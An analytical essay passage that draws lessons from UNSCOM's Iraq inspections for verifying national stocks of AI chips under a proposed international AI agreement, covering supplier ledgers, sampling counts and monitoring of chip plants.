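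7. On 17 August, it admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. Ten days earlier General Hussein Kamel Hassan, who had run the weapons programmes for long periods, had left Baghdad for Jordan.

UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) attributes the July admission to the import evidence and says that the August admission came only after the general's departure. Iraq had another motive in July. Its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had offered to settle the biological question if the prospects for lifting sanctions improved, and the day before the admission he told UNSCOM's chairman that the commission's June report was positive enough. By then the import figures had made the denial very hard to sustain, but they may not have determined when Iraq gave it up.

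The import records also pointed to something that reconnaissance had missed. In 1991, coalition bombers flattened the heavily defended chemical weapons site at Muthanna. They left the main germ-weapons plant, Al Hakam, untouched because it looked innocuous, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *New Era Threat*. Iraq later said that Al Hakam had produced about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990. A data centre with a few thousand chips could be just as inconspicuous from the air, but its chips would still appear in a seller's records.

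Iraq's response suggests that revealing such records too early can let a state fit its declaration to them. UNSCOM published the figure of 17 missing tonnes in April. According to the October edition of UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), UNSCOM's experts strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted the production figures in its July draft declaration to explain exactly that amount. Iraq later listed 705 of its 1,500 kilograms of peptone, a growth-media ingredient, as lost or wasted, and said that thieves had taken most of it from a school. UNSCOM thought Iraq had calculated the number to make its accounts balance.

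The delegates would therefore be unwise to show a state their estimate before it declares. A state that knows the estimate runs from 420,000 to 480,000 chips can declare 421,000 and hide any it has beyond that. If it has to guess the range, it risks declaring a number outside it.

### Where Iraq's suppliers could not help

Good supplier records can make a state's declaration believable when its word alone would not be enough, as UNSCOM's accounting for Iraq's missiles shows. Iraq, which had lied to UNSCOM for years, said it had imported 819 long-range missiles. A single supplier gave UNSCOM its delivery data and the serial numbers of engines and other parts, which UNSCOM called essential to the accounting. In November 1997, UNSCOM's members said they were satisfied that they had accounted for 817 of the 819.

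But Iraq had also made missiles itself, and UNSCOM could never verify what had happened to seven of them. Iraq had used the imports to conceal its own production. In 1992, it claimed to have secretly destroyed 89 imported missiles, when the true number was 83, to hide the fact that it was building engines. A state could do the same with AI chips by reporting that imported chips had burned out and putting their serial numbers on domestically made ones. This would work only if inspectors checked the serial numbers without examining the chips themselves.

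Supplier records also left UNSCOM too confident about chemical weapons. Governments whose companies had sold chemicals and equipment to Iraq had given it many documents, and in June 1995 it said it was confident that it had a good overall picture of Iraq's chemical weapons capabilities. Two months later, it obtained a large cache of Iraqi documents, from which it learned that Iraq had produced the nerve agent VX on an industrial scale and had not declared at least $100 million of procurement.

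More than 200 foreign suppliers had provided critical goods for Iraq's weapons programmes by 1990, according to UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM. AI chips have far fewer suppliers, and records from Nvidia, AMD, TSMC and three memory makers cover most of the foreign AI chips that a state could hold. Even so, the VX case is a reason to ask what the records leave out before treating a match between them and a state's declaration as proof of honesty.

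Inspectors could never reconcile the amount of growth media Iraq imported with Iraq's account of what happened to it. In 1999, UNSCOM described the quantity of imports as the "only fixed point" in its accounting, though Iraq had understated even that by at least 600 kilograms. The rest depended on Iraq's estimates of what it had used, spilled and destroyed. UNSCOM calculated that at least 460 kilograms of one ingredient, casein, was unaccounted for, enough to make 1,200 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin.

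*The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, part of a 2004 US Senate report on prewar intelligence, quotes an assessment that Iraq's output of anthrax and botulinum toxin could have been two to four times what it had admitted. After the 2003 invasion, American searchers found no stockpile. It was a mistake to treat the unexplained growth media, which showed how much Iraq might have made, as evidence of what it still had.

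Iraq had created much of this problem by destroying weapons and records without witnesses. It then had to prove that it had nothing left, which UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* calls "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". A state that scraps 30,000 old chips before inspectors arrive could face suspicion for as long as those chips would have been useful.

### Inspections that Iraq could not refuse

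The Security Council imposed the inspections on Iraq after it had lost a war, acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers enforcement, and backed them with sanctions. UNSCOM had the authority to go anywhere at any time. UNMOVIC says that these powers are unlikely to be a model for future inspections. The Council could not impose such inspections on the United States or China, since each can veto its resolutions.

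Suppliers could tell UNSCOM roughly how much growth media Iraq had bought. But UNSCOM needed inspectors in Iraq to count the 22 tonnes in storage, and Iraq's own declarations to learn how little Iraqi hospitals used. Without access, outsiders would have known that Iraq had bought a suspicious quantity, and Iraq could have said that all of it was still in storage.

If an AI agreement required states to declare every AI chip, its parties would have one advantage over UNSCOM, because they would not have to prove what the missing chips were for. Growth media has innocent uses, so UNSCOM had to show that Iraq could not have bought so much for its hospitals.

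South Africa shows how much easier it is to check a declaration when the state wants inspectors to succeed. It joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its nuclear material to the IAEA. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. With the government's permission, IAEA inspectors used the operating records of its enrichment plant to calculate how much bomb-grade uranium the plant could have produced, and compared this with the amount declared. According to UNMOVIC, the inspections went ahead without incident and the declaration was accepted.

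South Africa had already decided to give up its bombs, so its case is weak evidence of how well production records would expose a cheat. It is more useful as a model for an honest state that makes its own chips. Foreign sellers could not have told the IAEA how much uranium South Africa had enriched, just as they cannot say how many chips SMIC has made for Huawei. If China wanted others to believe a declaration of its domestic output, it could open SMIC's production logs, and inspectors could compare them with SMIC's purchases of wafers and chemicals and with Huawei's sales. Daily logs from several companies would be hard to invent afterwards without contradictions, and Iraq failed to fake even a few hospital receipts convincingly.

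### What China can learn about American chips

Supplier knowledge is much less useful to Beijing than to Washington. Nvidia, AMD, TSMC and the main makers of memory and lithography machines answer to the US government or work closely with it. American officials can demand an Nvidia sales record and get it within weeks. Chinese officials have to rely on company accounts, customs data, their intelligence services and public estimates such as Epoch AI's.

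Beijing could learn quite a lot about the overall size of the American stock of AI chips from public estimates. The United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity. Beijing could also see how much of this belonged to the largest cloud companies and confirm their biggest sites by satellite.

But the same percentage error allows far more hidden chips in the larger American stock. An error of 5% amounts to 100,000 H100-equivalents for a Chinese stock of 2 million and 700,000 for the American one. Those 700,000 could complete 12 training runs the size of Grok 4's in 100 days. To limit hidden American chips to 100,000, China would need records of the American stock about seven times as precise as the US records of the Chinese stock, but China's records are much worse.

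Public data also reveal little about the smaller owners, who hold roughly 3 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips worldwide. If an American agency had secretly bought a tenth of those chips, it could run five projects the size of Grok 4 at once, and Beijing could not tell from the published figures. Google's TPUs are even harder to track because most of them stay inside the company. Beijing can see what Broadcom earns from TPUs, but no customer outside Google can say where they went.

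China has some supplier knowledge of its own. Chinese firms such as Innolight make many of the optical transceivers that connect chips in American data centres, and Beijing could use their order books to estimate how fast those data centres are growing. Transceiver orders are a weak way to count chips, though, because different designs need different numbers of transceivers and American buyers could switch to other suppliers.

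### Whether Beijing would trust the records

Washington could offer to show China the ledgers, but Beijing would have reasons to doubt them, some of them political. It regards Taiwan as part of China and would not want to accept certificates from a Taiwanese government it doesn't recognise. It also knows that TSMC follows American export rules and that Nvidia needs American licences, so it would expect both companies to help Washington if asked.

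Forging the ledgers would still be difficult. To hide 300,000 H100s, Nvidia would have to leave more than $9 billion out of its audited accounts, assuming the price of about $31,000 per chip given in MIRI's draft. TSMC would have to hide the dies and the packaging, and SK Hynix or Samsung would have to omit 1.5 million stacks of memory. Both memory makers are South Korean companies that do a lot of business in China, and lying to Beijing would put that business at risk. Agreement between Nvidia's books and theirs would be better evidence than Nvidia's books alone, though all these companies are based in the United States or in countries that depend on it for their defence.

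A secret American project could get chips without forging ledgers. The government could buy them through a cloud company, and Nvidia would truthfully record a sale to that company, so Beijing could not learn from the ledger who used the chips. Washington has the same problem with a Malaysian cloud company but, unlike Beijing, it can threaten to cut off the company's chip supply.

UNSCOM's experience suggests that Beijing would worry about who handles the evidence as well as who supplies it. UNSCOM relied on staff, equipment and information from a few governments, and UNMOVIC acknowledges a strong perception that UNSCOM was under American influence. Iraq accused UNSCOM of gathering intelligence that an attacker could use, and for a time banned its American inspectors. UNMOVIC hired most of its staff directly rather than borrowing them from governments. A body that compared chip records would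 probably need to do this too, and to include enough Chinese analysts to check its calculations.

Scher and colleagues instead leave much of the checking to the parties themselves. Their draft gives special weight to independent verification by the United States and China, so neither would have to trust the other's analysts or those of an international body. This suits two countries that distrust each other, but it also preserves the imbalance unless China gains access to records it now lacks.

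### When the same records serve export controls

Washington mainly uses supplier records to stop China from getting chips. That makes the records less useful for verification in the long run, because Chinese buyers learn which purchases leave traces. Bloomberg could trace the Blackwell rack in Shanghai because a borrower had listed the rack's serial number in a public filing. After the publicity, the next borrower may well omit it. When TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, Huawei had more reason to use SMIC, which no foreign government can audit.

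China's reaction to location tracking shows how suspicion spreads from one use to the other. Nvidia was preparing software that can indicate which country a chip is in when TRT World reported that China's top cybersecurity regulator had asked the company whether such features could act as backdoors, giving the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia firmly denied it. President Trump had just said he would allow H200 exports to China, but analysts doubted that the Chinese authorities would let companies buy the chip.

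The regulator may have been looking for a reason to favour Huawei, since Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before anyone proposed tracking. But the worry is also reasonable, because a Chinese company that installed the software would regularly send reports about its data centres to servers run by Nvidia, which is subject to American law. Security specialists told TRT World that location checks need not compromise the chip or the customer's confidentiality. A Chinese official would find this more convincing if China could inspect the code and someone other than Nvidia ran the servers.

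Iraq had a similar complaint about sanctions. Aziz told UNSCOM's chairman that Iraq cooperated only because it wanted sanctions lifted, and Iraqi officials often said that inspectors would always ask for more to keep the sanctions in place. If China expects every chip it declares to help American prosecutors close another smuggling route, it has a reason to declare fewer chips even if it has no secret AI project. The delegates would then find a real gap in the declaration and could easily mistake it for evidence of such a project.

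An agreement could reduce this problem by barring the parties from using verification records to enforce export controls. That would be hard to accept in Washington, where Congress is trying to require tracking by law to catch diversion. It would also be difficult to police, since officials who had seen a chip's serial number would still know which distributor sold it. Ending the controls for states that joined would be simpler, but the United States would give up the advantage it hopes to gain from the controls.

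### Exchanging ledgers

Exchanging sales ledgers is the least intrusive way to turn private knowledge into shared evidence. Nvidia, AMD and the other sellers would list their deliveries by chip model, quarter and country, and the receiving state would list its imports the same way. To stop either side from adjusting its numbers, both could hand over sealed lists on the same day, or each could first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its list that would reveal any later change.

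Suppose sellers list 260,000 chips delivered to the invented state, and the state's own ledger shows 280,000 imported. The extra 20,000 probably arrived through smugglers, and the sellers have learned about a diversion they had missed. If the state's ledger shows only 200,000, the state has to explain what happened to the other 60,000 chips the sellers say they delivered. If both ledgers show 260,000, the match confirms the lawful imports, but the ledgers could still omit smuggled chips, because a state that wants to hide them will leave them out of its own.

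Companies would object to revealing their customers and volumes to foreign governments. Reporting only totals for each country would avoid naming customers but make discrepancies harder to trace. China would have to supply comparable ledgers for Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, and it may regard their output as a state secret. Exchanging documents wouldn't require anyone to admit inspectors, but both governments would still have to consent and tell their companies to cooperate.

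The UN's monitoring of Iraq's trade in goods with both civilian and military uses offers some encouraging evidence for this kind of reporting. Under the plan UNSCOM described in 1995, Iraq had to report its imports, and inspectors would tag the goods at the sites that received them. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC (2006), says the system gave a high degree of confidence that Iraq had not diverted the goods to weapons. But those inspectors could search anywhere in the country, so the result may owe as much to their powers as to the reporting.

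### A joint opening count

The parties could test the ledgers by counting chips together at the start of the agreement. Instead of counting everything, inspectors could make random checks like those that Scher and Thiergart propose, but pick the serial numbers from the sellers' list. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no missing chip is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

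If 5% of the chips are missing, a sample of 60 has only about a 5% chance of including none of the missing ones. An honest state will also have lost or scrapped a few chips, so one missing chip proves little. A sample of 1,000 would let inspectors estimate the missing share to within about one percentage point. For the 260,000 chips that the invented state imported lawfully, the error would be about 3,000 chips. That is far smaller than any error in the estimates of what it might have smuggled.

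Sampling works because the list of chips comes from the sellers. If the state drew up the list, it could leave out the hidden chips, and inspectors would find every chip they sampled. The method covers lawful imports very well. It covers domestic chips only as well as the domestic maker's records do, and smuggled chips only if sellers' records show that they went missing somewhere else. China would gain the most from using it to check the United States, where nearly all the chips come from companies that keep serial numbers, but only if Chinese or neutral inspectors could choose the sample and enter the buildings.

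### Agreed monitoring of chip plants

An initial count is soon out of date unless the parties also track new production. Article VI of MIRI's draft covers this, and the notes to the article on the website If Anyone Builds It propose monitoring high-bandwidth memory and processor dies first, followed by packaging, testing and server assembly. Inspectors would also track important inputs such as extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. This would give them production figures that did not come from the sellers, and both governments could see the same figures.

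According to the notes, inspectors could tell AI chips from phone processors by their large high-bandwidth memory and matrix-multiplication circuits, though designs will change. Inspectors who looked only for high-bandwidth memory would probably already miss Huawei's 950PR, so they would need to examine the processor as well.

This again needs the consent of each plant's government. Taiwan would presumably keep officials from Beijing out of TSMC, because they could learn its manufacturing methods. Taiwan might accept staff from a neutral body, but Beijing would then have to trust them. Inspectors could also stay outside the most sensitive areas and count finished chips as they left the packaging plant, much as American inspectors under the INF Treaty watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory. They would learn less about TSMC's methods, but they would also have fewer chances to notice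 chips that left by another route.

China would have to admit inspectors to SMIC, CXMT and the plants that serve Huawei. It might agree to this in exchange for easier purchases of foreign chips. But the notes deliberately exclude chipmaking machines from the presumption of approval. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but a plant can produce them for much longer, and MIRI fears that a country could join the agreement, build up its own industry and then leave. Beijing could see this as an offer to sell it chips only as long as it does not learn to make them.

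If monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible, the notes suggest banning the manufacture of new AI chips. The parties would then have no new chips to track, but inspectors would still need permission to enter the plants and confirm that they had closed or switched to making other chips.
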